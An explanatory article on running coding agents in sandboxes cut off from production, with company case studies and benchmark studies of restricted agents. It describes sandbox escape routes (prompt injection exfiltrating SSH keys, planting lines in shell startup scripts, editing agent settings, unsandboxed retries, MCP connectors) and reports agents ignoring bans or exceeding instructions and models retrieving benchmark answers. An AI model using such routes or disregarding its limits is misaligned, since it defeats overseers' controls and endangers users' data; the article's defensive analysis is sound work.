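# How useful a coding agent is without access to production, and how its work gets into use

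## What does it mean to keep a coding agent away from production?

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can read files, edit code, run commands and act on the results. Software teams use these agents to fix bugs, write tests and add features. Production means the live systems and data that serve real users, such as the servers behind a bank's app and the database that holds account balances. An agent with access to production can repair a failing service immediately, but it can also delete the balances.

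One way to prevent that kind of damage is to run the agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits its access to files, network and credentials. These limits come from outside the agent, so they do not depend on the model's behavior. Thoughtworks' *Sandboxed execution for coding agents* (2026), an entry in the software consultancy's regular survey of tools and techniques, recommends sandboxing by default. A sandbox that blocks all access to production produces a confined agent, which can neither read from live systems nor write to them. Somebody else then has to look things up in those systems and put the agent's work into them.

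### From an edited file to a live system

A coding agent runs in a short loop. A program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model either answers or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The loop repeats until the model stops requesting tools, and a single turn can include hundreds of calls. The main product is often the code the agent changed along the way, and the closing message only reports on it.

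Anthropic's Claude Code works in much the same way. In an example from *How Claude Code works*, a user asks the agent to fix failing tests. The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and then run the tests again. The second run gives the agent evidence about its edit without anyone's help. If the tests still fail, the agent repeats the loop.

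Now suppose someone asks for a "like" button on a website, which is the example in Anthropic's *Loop engineering*. The agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands back the result. No visitor to the site can see the button yet, because it exists only in one working copy of the code. In a typical team it still has this far to go:

1. The agent, or the person using it, opens a pull request: a proposed set of code changes that others can inspect before it joins the shared codebase.
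2. Continuous integration (CI), a service that builds and tests each proposed change automatically, runs its checks.
3. Someone other than the author reads the change and approves it or sends it back.
4. The team merges the change into the shared codebase.
5. Deployment puts the merged version into production, and visitors see the button.

Teams vary in how strictly they hold to this. The blog post *Separation of Duties* describes a set-up that blocks any change that fails the automatic checks or lacks the colleague's approval. New code can also sit on the live servers for some time before it does anything for users. O'Reilly's *Compliance as code* describes teams that ship larger changes behind a switch that is off by default.

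A confined agent can open the pull request and rework it when the checks or the reviewer turn up a fault. It cannot deploy.

### Levels of access

Splitting an agent's access into levels is more useful than treating it as something the agent either has or lacks. The levels here are ordered by how close each one brings the agent to real users.

| Level | What it allows | Does a confined agent have it? |
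|---|---|---|
| Reading files | Studying the codebase, and usually editing a working copy of it | Yes |
| Running code | Building the software, running tests and scripts | Yes, inside the sandbox |
| Reaching approved network hosts | Downloading software packages, using test systems | Usually, for the hosts on a list |
| Reading internal documents and tickets | Seeing bug reports, design notes, past decisions | Often |
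| Reading live logs and data | Seeing real errors, traffic and customer records | No |
| Changing live systems | Restarting a service, altering a database, deploying | No |

An organisation can grant these permissions in other combinations, and some do. An agent is confined if it lacks the last two, whichever of the others it has. Reading live logs and data is read access to production, and changing live systems is write access.

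So an agent cut off from production may still have the company's whole codebase, a machine on which to run the tests as often as needed, packages from public registries, and a ticket into which a support engineer has pasted the exact error that a customer saw. The boundary blocks the agent's own connection to live systems, but some facts about those systems can still reach it. Thoughtworks adds that a productive sandbox needs everything required for building and testing, along with a secure way to log in to services such as GitHub, where many teams keep their code. An experiment that takes away the network or the ability to run code therefore tests a much harsher restriction than confinement.

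Read access and write access also carry different dangers. An agent that reads live data can leak it, while one that changes live systems can break them, often irreversibly. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it so that a user can undo a bad edit, but Anthropic notes that such snapshots aren't possible for actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems.

### How the boundary works

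Keeping a coding agent away from production takes enforced limits, because the model may ignore or misread an instruction to stay away. Claude Code's sandbox is a well-documented example that combines limits on files, network and credentials.

The operating system enforces the file limits, using Seatbelt on macOS and a tool named bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic's sandbox documentation, a command that the agent runs can by default write only to the project's folder and a temporary folder. The same limits apply to every process that the command starts. This is stronger than a filter that inspects a command's text before it runs, because the operating system restricts what the running program does, even if the command looks harmless. However, unless the user tightens the settings, a command can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys.

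A command in the sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program that runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the name of each requested host against a list of approved hosts, which starts empty. Tools that don't support proxies, including most database drivers, fail even when their host is on the list. This side effect keeps many commands away from databases, but it is a poor safeguard because many live systems have a web interface, and a command can still connect to an internal web address on the approved list.

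Credentials need separate protection because a stolen key can be used from anywhere. The user can block a credential, so that commands in the sandbox never see it, or mask it, so that they see only a placeholder. When a command sends a request containing the placeholder to an approved host, the proxy swaps in the real value. The command can then log in to GitHub, for example, without ever holding the token. Masking works only if the user lets the proxy decrypt the traffic, which it does not do by default. There is also no built-in list of secrets, so someone has to name each one. In the cloud version of Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the keys for publishing and signing code never enter the sandbox, and a separate proxy attaches them when the agent sends its code out.

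The file limits and the network limits depend on each other. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page or a file, and the model follows it as if the user had written it. If the sandbox limits files but not the network, the attacker can use planted text to make the agent read the user's SSH key, a small file that lets its holder log in to other machines, and send it to an outside server. The default file limits don't stop the agent from reading the key, and nothing stops it from sending the key. If the key opens a production server, the attacker then has the production access that the agent was never meant to have.

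If the sandbox instead limits the network but not files, the agent cannot contact the outside server directly, but it can add a line to the script that runs whenever the user opens a terminal window. The next time the user opens one, that line runs outside the sandbox with the user's own network access and can contact the server. For the same reason, Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to the agent's own settings files, even inside the project folder, where other writes are allowed. A command that could edit those files could widen its own permissions for the next run.

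With both limits in place, the agent can work unattended for long stretches, and Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts in its own use by 84%. But switching on the sandbox doesn't fully confine the agent, because it covers only the shell commands the agent runs. It doesn't cover the agent's built-in file tools or MCP servers, which are connectors that link an agent to outside services such as a ticket system or a database. Bolin reports the same gap in Codex, where each connector has to supply its own safeguards. A connector to the live customer database would give an agent read access to production even with every sandbox setting at its strictest. Two smaller gaps are that the sandbox is off by default and that, once it is on, its default settings let the agent retry a blocked command outside it, often after a person or a second model has approved the retry. An administrator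 can forbid these retries. Anthropic warns that the sandbox is "not a complete isolation boundary".

Running the whole agent, connectors included, in a container or a virtual machine closes most of these gaps, but not all. Anthropic's comparison of isolation methods notes that any permitted network route can leak whatever the agent can read, and that an agent with a writable copy of the project can still put bad code into it. That code may later go to production through the ordinary route, with a person's approval. Confinement removes the agent's direct access to live systems and leaves the pull request as the main way it can affect them.

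### Human programmers work under similar rules

Auditors have long wanted similar limits on human programmers. Under a principle called separation (or segregation) of duties, the person who writes a change should not be the person who releases it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) explains the principle in its *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (2024), a guide for auditors of federal computer systems. In GAO's example, programmers should not be able to move code into production and "should not have access to production software or data". That rules out reading as well as writing, which is almost exactly how a confined agent is restricted. GAO warns that poor separation can lead to fraudulent or erroneous transactions, improper program changes and damaged systems. Where an organisation is too small to split the work, GAO accepts substitutes such as a supervisor's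 review or later monitoring of the audit records.

Private firms encounter the same idea in PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard. Stanford University IT's *Change Control Policy*, written to comply with it, separates development and production roles and enforces this separation with access controls. A companion policy, *Custom Application Code Change Reviews Policy*, requires someone other than the author to review code changes. The audit firm Schellman reports that almost all assessments, regardless of the standard, compare the people who can write source code with the people who can promote it to production.

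The rules differ in what access they restrict. A control from the US standards institute NIST, which Aerospace Corporation's *Access Restrictions for Change* reproduces, limits the privilege to change production systems but does not cover reading them. Georgia Technology Authority's *Separate Production and Development Environments* (2008), a standard of the US state of Georgia, lets agencies either prohibit developers' access to production or limit it to troubleshooting and record everything the developers do there. The exception for troubleshooting is significant because a programmer who cannot see production is most stuck when there is a live fault. Schellman likewise mentions developers who go into production to fix problems as they arise. These sources are all rules and auditors' impressions, so they do not show what share of programmers work without access, but they do show that many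 organisations consider the arrangement workable and have built a release process around it.

A confined agent can use that process too. Its pull request can go through the same checks and review as a programmer's, and the same people or systems can deploy it. They may not be able to keep up with an agent's output, which is one reason to treat two questions separately.

What a confined agent can produce depends on the task. It may be able to write a whole script that moves customer records into a new format and test it on made-up records. But if a page loads slowly for some customers on some days, and the cause shows up only in the live logs, the agent may be unable to diagnose the problem until somebody fetches those logs.

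The other question is what it takes to put the product to use, and an agent that does very well on the first question can still leave people with a great deal of work on this one. Someone has to decide whether the finished script is good enough to run, which is called verification, and then run it on the real records. A handoff is the point at which the agent's output passes to a person or another system for this work. A round trip is a handoff out of the sandbox followed by the return of a result that the agent needs. If the script fails on a record that nobody foresaw, for example, the agent needs to see the error before it can continue. The slow page could take several round trips, one for each new look at the logs.

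## What have companies got from agents that cannot reach production?

The payments company Stripe runs coding agents, which it calls minions, on machines that hold no real user data and have no connection to its production services. An engineer requests a change through Slack, and a minion works on it alone until it has a pull request that passes CI and is ready for a person to review. In Stripe's *Minions*, a blog post from February 2026, the engineer Alistair Gray reported that Stripe was merging over a thousand of these pull requests a week. In the second part, published ten days later, Gray raised the figure to over 1,300. People reviewed all of these pull requests, and none contained human-written code.

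### How the minions work

Each minion gets its own cloud machine, which Stripe calls a devbox. Stripe's engineers also write their own code on devboxes, which hold a recent copy of the codebase and run the services under development. Preparing a devbox from scratch is slow because the codebase has hundreds of millions of lines, so Stripe keeps a pool of them ready and can supply one within ten seconds. Because each minion has its own devbox, an engineer can start several minions at once without their edits conflicting.

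The devboxes are part of Stripe's test environment, and they cannot reach arbitrary internet addresses either. A minion's mistake damages one replaceable machine, so Stripe gives minions full permissions inside the devbox and lets them run commands without human approval. Stripe had built these machines for its human engineers long before coding agents existed, so confining the agents probably took little extra work. A company whose developers still test against live systems would have to build such an environment first.

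A minion also needs information about Stripe that isn't in the code. It gets this through Toolshed, an internal server with nearly 500 tools for Stripe's own systems and outside services. By default a minion has only a small selection, because Stripe finds that agents do better with fewer, well-chosen tools. With these it can look up internal documents, tickets and build results, and search the code. Before the run starts, an ordinary program also fetches the contents of any promising links in the request.

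The devbox's own limits don't cover connectors like these, and Stripe has a separate control system that stops minions from using them for destructive actions. Engineers can add more groups of tools to their own minions, though, and blocking destructive actions doesn't by itself stop a tool from returning sensitive data. How well minions are kept from reading such data therefore depends partly on what each tool exposes.

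The work follows what Stripe calls a blueprint, a fixed sequence of steps written in code. In some steps, such as "Implement task" and "Fix CI failures", the agent decides what to do. An ordinary program handles the others, such as checking the code's style or pushing the changes to the shared repository, the same way every time. These steps need no calls to the model, and the agent cannot forget them. Teams can write their own blueprints for unusual jobs, and some have done so for migrations (moving code from one library, format or system to another) that were too irregular for a conventional script.

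Most of the feedback comes from tests. A quick style check takes less than five seconds on the devbox. The minion then pushes its change to CI, which picks the relevant tests from a collection of over three million. (Port's *Inside Stripe's software factory* reports that another Stripe team counted about 1.2 million, but the two teams may be counting different units.) Some failing tests come with an automatic fix, which CI applies. If others still fail, the minion gets one chance to repair its code and push again. After the second CI run, the branch goes back to the engineer even if tests are still failing. Stripe set this limit because each run takes time and money, and it expects an agent to gain less from each further attempt.

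An engineer who doesn't like the result can send the minion more instructions or finish the job by hand. Stripe regards a partly correct run as a good starting point. The 1,300 excludes work finished by hand, so it leaves out some of what the minions contribute. It also excludes failures, and neither post gives the number of runs that engineers started, so the minions' success rate can't be calculated.

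### How much of Stripe's work this is

Stripe's engineers created over 57,000 pull requests with the help of AI in March 2026, according to Stripe's *Developer keynote*. InfoQ's *Stripe Engineers Deploy Minions, Autonomous Agents Producing Thousands of Pull Requests Weekly* (2026) reports that minions were still producing over 1,300 a week that month. That comes to about 5,800 for the month, or 10% of the 57,000. The keynote gives a rounder figure for minions of "over 1,000" a week, which would make their share 8%.

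The comparison is rough for two reasons. First, Michelle Bu, who leads developer experience at Stripe, introduced the 57,000 as "beyond these one shot PRs", which may mean that it excludes the minions' pull requests. In that case, their share of the total is 7 to 9%. Second, the 57,000 are pull requests that engineers created, some of which they may never have merged, while Stripe's two posts count only merged ones. About a tenth is as exact an estimate as the data support.

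Bu added that the number of AI-assisted pull requests had grown by 140% in three months, which implies it started at about 24,000 a month. The increase was more than five times the minions' total output, so most of the growth came from engineers who worked alongside an agent.

This tenth includes only the work that agents did unattended. The share done by agents without access to production could be much larger. Stripe's engineers write most of their own code in an editor connected to a devbox. If they use their AI tools there too, those agents are cut off from production in much the same way, but they work beside an engineer who can answer a question or look something up in a live system.

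A later figure is higher but less precise. Background Agents' *Stripe Minions* (2026), a summary of a talk Gray gave on 6 May 2026, mentions thousands of agent-written pull requests a week, with people still reviewing the code. That suggests at least 2,000 a week, unless the count includes other agents' pull requests.

Many of these changes are probably small. Stripe's engineers told InfoQ that minions do best on well-defined tasks such as adjusting configuration, upgrading dependencies (the outside packages a program relies on) and minor refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does). When CI detects a flaky test, one that passes or fails at random, it opens a ticket with a button that starts a minion to fix it. During the keynote, Bu had a minion remove a "public preview" badge from a documentation page. For tasks like these, the request and the codebase usually contain everything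 the agent needs, so it hardly matters that the agent can't see production.

### Spotify's tighter sandbox

At first, Spotify's agent, Honk, had even less access than a minion. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes Honk running in a container with few programs and almost no connection to surrounding systems. Honk could see the relevant code, edit files and run verifiers, which are programs that build the code and test it. Other software pushed the code and wrote to Slack. A second model, the judge, compared each change with the original request and vetoed about a quarter of sessions, most often because Honk had gone beyond its instructions. Honk corrected course after about half of these vetoes and failed to do so in the rest, or roughly one session in eight overall.

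Spotify built a coding agent called Honk to do maintenance across thousands of software components. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) reports that its teams had merged more than 1,500 of the agent's pull requests by November 2025. The changes included modernising Java code and moving data pipelines, the programs that process data in stages, to a new version of their framework. Spotify reports that this took 60 to 90% less time than writing the code by hand, but it doesn't explain how it measured the saving or whether it counted the reviewers' time.

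A later instalment of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* is more informative because it describes what went wrong. A data team wanted to retire two datasets. About 1,800 data pipelines, built with three different frameworks, depended on them directly. Honk could not look up the structure of a dataset or read outside documentation, so the team had to put everything it needed into the prompt. The first prompt, adapted from a migration guide for human engineers, left gaps, so Honk guessed which new field matched each old one and was often wrong. It began to perform well once the team listed the matching fields in tables.

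This approach failed for one of the frameworks, Scio. Teams used Scio in such different ways that a complete prompt became unmanageable, and the data team gave up on migrating those pipelines with Honk for the time being. Repositories for the other two frameworks rarely contained unit tests, so Honk couldn't check its own work there, and the teams that owned the pipelines tested the changes by hand before merging them. In the end the data team rolled out 240 pull requests.

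Much of this trouble came from limits stricter than a lack of access to production. An agent without that access can still be allowed to read internal documents, and a description of a dataset's fields need not include any customer's data. Spotify has since been adding ways for Honk to gather its own context, such as reading tickets and documentation. Access to more documents would not supply the missing tests.

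Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*, a post about a 2026 talk by the company's chief architect, Niklas Gustavsson, reports that Honk can now also run builds in CI on several operating systems. Spotify's latest Java migration across its backend services took three days, and Gustavsson said that one engineer can now do in a few days what used to take hundreds of teams weeks or months. The agents do measurably worse in parts of the codebase where teams have followed different conventions, which fits the experience with Scio.

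### Ramp and Uber

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, reports a much larger share than Stripe does. In January 2026, InfoQ's *Ramp Builds Internal Coding Agent That Powers 30% of Engineering Pull Requests* reported that Ramp's agent, Inspect, accounted for about 30% of merged pull requests in the company's main repositories. In February, Workman's *How Ramp built a full context background coding agent on Modal* (2026) put the share at over half, and by May it was about 75%, according to Port's *Inside Ramp's software factory*.

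Inspect runs in a sandbox, but it isn't a confined agent, because it has a form of read access to production that Stripe's minions lack. According to Port, Inspect's tools include a read-only copy of the production database, with sensitive data removed, and Sentry and Datadog, services that collect errors and measurements from running software. Ramp believes an agent needs the same context as an engineer.

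The gap between Ramp's 75% and Stripe's tenth doesn't measure what is lost by confining an agent, because Ramp's figure is a share of all merged pull requests, while Stripe's is a share of those made with AI. Inspect's sessions also involve more collaboration. In Linear's *The coding agent behind 75% of Ramp’s merged PRs*, a designer takes a piece of work most of the way with the agent and then hands the session to an engineer. Ramp was also already giving Inspect broad access when its share was 30%, so access alone can't explain the later rise.

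Uber also has a background agent named Minion, unrelated to Stripe's. It produced 11% of merged pull requests in May 2026, according to Background Agents' *Inside Uber's agent-ready platform behind 11% of merged PRs* (2026). Uber first used it for routine work that took up engineers' attention. The agent builds on Uber's remote development environments, but that doesn't establish whether it is confined. Later in the year, the Uber engineer Uday Kiran Medisetty attributed more than 70% of the company's pull requests to agents, whether they ran on an engineer's own machine or in the cloud. The two figures come from different months, but at Uber too, unattended agents seem to produce a minority of all agent output.

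### What a merged pull request is worth

At Stripe, a merged pull request means that the change passed the automatic checks and that an engineer was willing to put it into software that moves more than a trillion dollars a year. With over a thousand of the agent's pull requests merged each week, it is hard to argue that an agent without access to production is useless. The count doesn't show how useful the agent is or how much more it could do with access.

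Counts of pull requests are hard to interpret because pull requests vary in size. Removing a badge counts as much as adding a new payment method. The number also depends on how people split their work and which week they choose to report. In the blog post *Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* (2026), a developer at the company Imprint admits to "cooking" the figures. The best calendar week had 115 merged pull requests, but the best run of seven days had 170. About 20 of the 170 were for internal tools and similar work. The rest went to production, though not all of them turned on a feature for users.

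Spotify automated a large number of pull requests without AI. Since mid-2024, about half of its pull requests had come from conventional scripts that update configuration files and dependencies. Its automated maintenance pull requests now total more than 2.5 million, and Spotify merges the vast majority without human review. Honk's first 1,500 pull requests are few by comparison, but their number is a poor measure of their value, because they made changes that the scripts couldn't handle well.

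Comparing engineers who use AI heavily with those who don't introduces another error, because productive engineers may simply be the first to take up new tools. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, quotes Uber's account that its heaviest users produced 52% more pull requests than engineers who used AI less. Uber's analysts tried to separate the tool's effect from this selection by comparing the change in heavy users' output with an estimate of how it would have changed without the tool. In DX's *Uber’s journey of measuring AI impact on developer productivity*, the Uber analyst Abhishek Tibrewal reports a 19% increase for heavy users, who made up about 8% of engineers. The two figures may cover different periods and tools, but the gap shows how far a raw comparison could mislead. The 19% dates from the time of assistants such as Copilot and Cursor, so it isn't an estimate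 for unattended agents.

Most of these accounts don't cover the quality of the agents' changes. Orosz complained that Uber's didn't mention it at all. Spotify says the worst failure is a change that passes CI but does the wrong thing, and if a reviewer misses the fault, it is counted as a success. Stripe's two posts don't report how many of the minions' changes engineers later reversed, or how many caused an incident.

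Companies also choose what to publish, and one whose confined agents achieved little would have no particular reason to write about them. Stripe's posts end by inviting readers to apply for jobs, and some of the figures about Ramp come from firms that sell it software. Port found no data on how many Ramp engineers had tried Inspect and stopped using it. Spotify's account of the dataset migration deserves more weight than most because the company admits to an abandoned framework and a lot of manual testing.

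### A better measure

Uber tried to do better by estimating the years of developers' time that AI had saved. According to Ty Smith, who presented the work with Tibrewal, the measure made engineers worry that the company was calculating how replaceable they were. The estimates also had to be revised constantly as the tools changed, and Uber's leaders couldn't use them to answer the questions they cared about. Uber now favours "feature velocity", the rate at which it delivers useful capabilities, because an agent given a single task can open many pull requests that do nothing for customers.

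Counting new features is a poor way to measure much of what confined agents do, however. A successful Java migration adds no features, and users shouldn't notice it. Finished jobs are a better measure of maintenance. Spotify, for example, reports that a whole migration took three days.

A fuller measure would cover all the tasks that people give an agent, including those it fails. For each kind of task, a company would record how many results were in use and still working some months later, and how many hours people spent on the tasks, including time spent writing requests, reviewing and testing changes, and looking up whatever the agent couldn't see. To measure the effect of confinement, the company could assign similar tasks at random to two copies of the same agent, one with read access to production. None of these companies has reported such a comparison.

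Spotify estimates that Honk saved about ten engineering weeks on the dataset migration, but it gives the same estimate for doing the whole migration by hand, including the Scio pipelines that the team dropped. Even if the estimate is right, ten weeks is about 400 hours, or 100 minutes for each of the 240 pull requests. If the owners spent half an hour testing and reviewing each one, that would take 120 of the 400 hours. The time that the data team spent writing the prompts would also have to be subtracted.

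## How much does an agent lose when it cannot run code or use the network?

None of these companies has reported testing the same agent with and without a restriction, but several research groups have. One experiment stopped agents from running a project's code, a much harsher limit than confinement. Another restricted agents' network access in the way many sandboxes do. On short bug fixes, agents that couldn't run code solved almost as many tasks as agents that could, but the losses were larger on other kinds of work.

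### Fixing bugs without running the code

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (*To Run or Not to Run*, 2026) gave three coding agents 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in public Python projects. The agent gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and the benchmark then runs its own tests to check whether the bug is fixed. Half the tasks came from the Lite subset and half from the Verified subset, which people had screened for faulty tasks.

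Each agent tried every task under five settings, making 3,000 attempts. In the strictest setting, the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the researchers didn't install the packages the project depends on. Two settings limited the agent to one or three test runs. Another let it run anything but asked it to keep the cost in mind, and the last had no limits. The table compares the strictest setting with the unlimited one. The savings are in time and in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, which providers charge for.

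| Agent | Tasks | Solved without running code | Solved with unlimited runs | Tokens saved by not running | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63% | 64% | 56% | 48% |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64% | 67% | 62% | 54% |
| Codex | Lite | 74% | 73% | 14% | 8% |
| Codex | Verified | 73% | 75% | 1% | none |
| OpenCode | Lite | 7% | 6% | 26% | 43% |
| OpenCode | Verified | 13% | 14% | 68% | 67% |

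Codex saved little because it ran few tests even with no limit, about three per task compared with about nine for Claude Code. OpenCode, an open-source agent that used a small model here, did best when limited to one test run, solving 14% and 17% of tasks. With unlimited runs, test output filled the model's context window, and the agent returned no fix in nearly half of its attempts.

The ban relied mostly on the agent following instructions, and Claude Code didn't always follow them. Under the ban, it tried to run tests about 0.8 times per task, and about half of those attempts returned a usable result. With no limits, it got about five usable results per task. To check whether these lapses explained the outcome, the researchers repeated the Verified half for Claude Code with the tool itself blocking test commands. It solved 63%, compared with 67% with unlimited runs.

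### Why running the code helped so little

The bug report and the source code were usually enough for an agent to find where a bug came from, so it rarely needed to reproduce the bug by running code before editing. On the tasks that Claude Code and Codex solved both with and without running code, they edited a correct file more than 95% of the time in either setting. When Claude Code did try to reproduce a bug, only about half of the runs produced anything that pointed to the fault.

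An agent that can run code can test its fix. But in 54 to 66% of the two commercial agents' attempts, the agent made one edit and never changed it, whether or not it could run code. Many of these fixes were right the first time, so a test could only have confirmed them.

Testing didn't lead the agents to correct many of their wrong fixes either. When an agent tested its edit but still failed the task, at least one of its own checks had passed in 81% of cases for Claude Code and 100% for Codex. An agent that has misunderstood a bug is likely to choose a test based on the same misunderstanding.

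However, some of those failed fixes may have been correct. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the Verified tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or at least 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject working solutions. An agent can fail such a task no matter how carefully it tests its work, so these tasks make the benefit of running code look smaller than it is.

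A milder restriction gave a similar result. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, changed the prompts given to four models to encourage or discourage writing new test files. Across 500 Verified tasks, this changed the number each model solved by 0 to 13. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on only 2.4% of tasks under the ordinary prompt and still solved 71.8%. The agents could still run the project's existing tests, so the result concerns the value of writing more tests.

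### What the average hides

Suppose an agent can solve 95 of 100 tasks by reading the code, and the other five only by measuring the program as it runs. Banning it from running code would lower its success rate by five percentage points overall, but it would fail nearly all the tasks of a team that mainly speeds up slow programs. Lin and colleagues, whose 200 tasks were all bug fixes, name performance work and security flaws that show up only when the program runs as likely exceptions to their findings.

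Even among these, 26 of Claude Code's 200 outcomes changed between the strictest setting and the unlimited one. It solved 15 tasks only when it could run code and 11 only when it couldn't, a net loss of four tasks without code execution. Some of these outcomes would have changed anyway, because an agent can succeed on one try and fail on the next. Each task got only one try per setting, so the experiment can't separate chance changes from those caused by running code.

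The study also can't rule out a moderate average loss. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Code over all 200 tasks runs from a loss of seven points to a gain of three. In the researchers' own analysis, only one of six comparisons (Codex on Verified) was precise enough to exclude a difference of more than five points. The data don't show that running code matters more for complicated fixes. On the 13 Verified tasks whose official fix changed the code in four or more places, Claude Code solved six without running code and three with it, but that is too few tasks to show much either way.

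*AgentModernize* (2026) has a more extreme example of effects cancelling out. Its system rewrites old business software, and the researchers tested it on eight scenarios with and without feedback from a component that checks the new code. The average score was 23.0% with feedback and 23.8% without. But feedback raised the score on one scenario from 0% to 53.3%, and lowered it on another from 75.8% to 12.1% because the corrections broke working code.

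The loss also depends on the kind of task. In *Harness Engineering for Software Engineering via Modular Executable Dev-Primitives* (2026), researchers removed the results of running code from their own agent framework and changed nothing else. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on a refactoring benchmark fell 9.5 points from 31.0, a loss of almost a third. The score on SWE-bench fell only 3.2 points from 97.0%, but this roughly doubled the share of tasks the agent failed, from 3.0% to 6.2%.

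That result also shows that the average loss on bug fixes was still small with a newer model, which matters because newer models have overtaken the two in the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Memorisation is harder to rule out as a reason for the small loss. The fixes for SWE-bench's bugs are public, and a model trained on a fix has less need to test it. Lin and colleagues found that Claude Code produced the same fix in both settings on only 24% of tasks, and Codex on 1%, so word-for-word recall is unlikely to be the main explanation. A model could still remember the idea of a fix and write it differently. The training data of OpenCode's model ends before the Verified set came out, and the agent lost only a point on that set without running code, but it solved so few tasks that this is weak evidence against memorisation.

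A company would also save less than the benchmark results suggest, because the benchmark ran the final tests in every setting without counting their cost. If an agent at work never runs the code, CI or a person has to find its mistakes, and each mistake sent back means another round of fixing and checking.

### An agent with a single tool

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) compared three set-ups for Claude Code and Codex, all of which could run code. One had the agent's normal tools for searching, editing and running commands. Another removed the editing tools but kept the command line. The narrowest had a single tool that runs Python or shell scripts and keeps its state between calls. The experiment therefore tested the effect of changing the agent's interface, not of removing its ability to run code.

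The agents worked on 93 computation tasks that the researchers wrote, such as processing data, and on 100 bug fixes from SWE-bench, with three tries at each task. The table compares the single tool with the cheaper of the other two set-ups.

| Agent | Tasks | Change in success (points) | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Computation | 0.0 | −24.6% |
| Codex | Computation | +2.5 | −6.7% (not significant) |
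| Claude Code | Bug fixes | −1.7 | +14.4% (not significant) |
| Codex | Bug fixes | +0.3 | −19.9% |

None of the differences in success was statistically significant. The costs varied because the two agents used the tool differently. On bug fixes, Codex combined several look-ups in one script and shortened very long outputs, so it had less text to read. Claude Code had to write scripts for edits its normal editing tool would have made directly, and it produced 40% more output. Most of its extra cost came from tasks it was failing anyway. On tasks that every set-up usually solved, the extra cost fell to 4%.

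The single tool therefore helped most when there was a lot to compute and little to edit, or when the agent was good at combining steps. The evidence is firmer for Claude Code, because the researchers could switch off its other tools. They only instructed Codex not to use its editing tool, although it used it anyway in fewer than 1% of cases.

The repeated attempts also show how much the results of such experiments depend on luck. Claude Code tried each of the 100 bug-fixing tasks nine times, three times in each set-up, and had the same outcome every time on only 74 of them. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, chance probably also accounts for some of the 26 outcomes that changed.

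A tool that runs any script can do whatever the sandbox permits, so a short list of tools is not a safety measure.

### What the default network limits block

According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a Codex task in OpenAI's cloud starts with a setup script that has full internet access and can install whatever the project needs. The agent then takes over, by default without internet access. In June 2025, OpenAI added an option to give the agent access (Willison, 2025, *Codex agent internet access*). Codex on a user's own computer also keeps the network off by default.

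Users who turn on internet access can allow every site, build their own list of allowed sites from scratch, or choose a ready-made list for downloading common packages. They can also restrict the agent to request types meant for fetching data rather than sending it. One of OpenAI's reasons for caution is prompt injection. In its example, the malicious instructions come from an ordinary-looking bug report.

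GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has more network access by default. Its firewall is on, but it allows a list of approved hosts that covers the package registries of popular programming languages, operating-system packages, container images and browser downloads. If the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to reach it, so the reviewer can see what the agent was missing. Like the sandboxes of Claude Code and Codex, the firewall doesn't cover MCP servers. It also doesn't cover setup steps. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced a way to approve a host, such as an internal package registry, for a whole organisation.

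When Copilot finds halfway through a task that it needs another package, it can usually download it from a public registry. Codex, with its default settings, has to manage without the package or leave the job for someone to finish. Neither agent can look up a library's current documentation on an arbitrary website through the shell, or run a test that calls an outside service, unless someone has approved the host.

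Approving a host doesn't always let an agent reach it. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user's end-to-end tests couldn't reach the external service they were meant to call. Another user replied that the program had to be configured to send its requests through the proxy. A third had approved the host and still got the same error.

### How often a blocked connection stops a task

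Researchers seldom compare agents with and without the open internet, because a connected agent can look up the answer to a public benchmark. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of writing documentation, cuts the connection for that reason. In an earlier version, 31% of runs had retrieved the original pull request. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) cites an audit in which one leading model had retrieved 63% of its successful fixes on a harder version of SWE-bench rather than working them out. A bug in a company's private code has no such answer online, so a comparison on these benchmarks would overstate how much internet access helps there. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) did not use full isolation, however, because its agents needed to install packages.

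*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this loss. It tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 89 command-line tasks such as compiling software and setting up servers. Under the strictest policy, agents could reach only 205 approved domains, could write only to a few folders and had no administrator rights. Success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 points, depending on the model, and the cost per task rose by 16 to 167%.

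Most of that loss probably wasn't due to the network. The researchers also tested a policy that removed only administrator rights. On the 82 tasks that were still possible under the strictest policy, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when agents lost those rights, and to 65.1% when they also faced the network and file limits. The extra 1.8 points don't isolate the network's effect, because an agent that has already failed to install a package for lack of rights can't fail again for lack of a connection.

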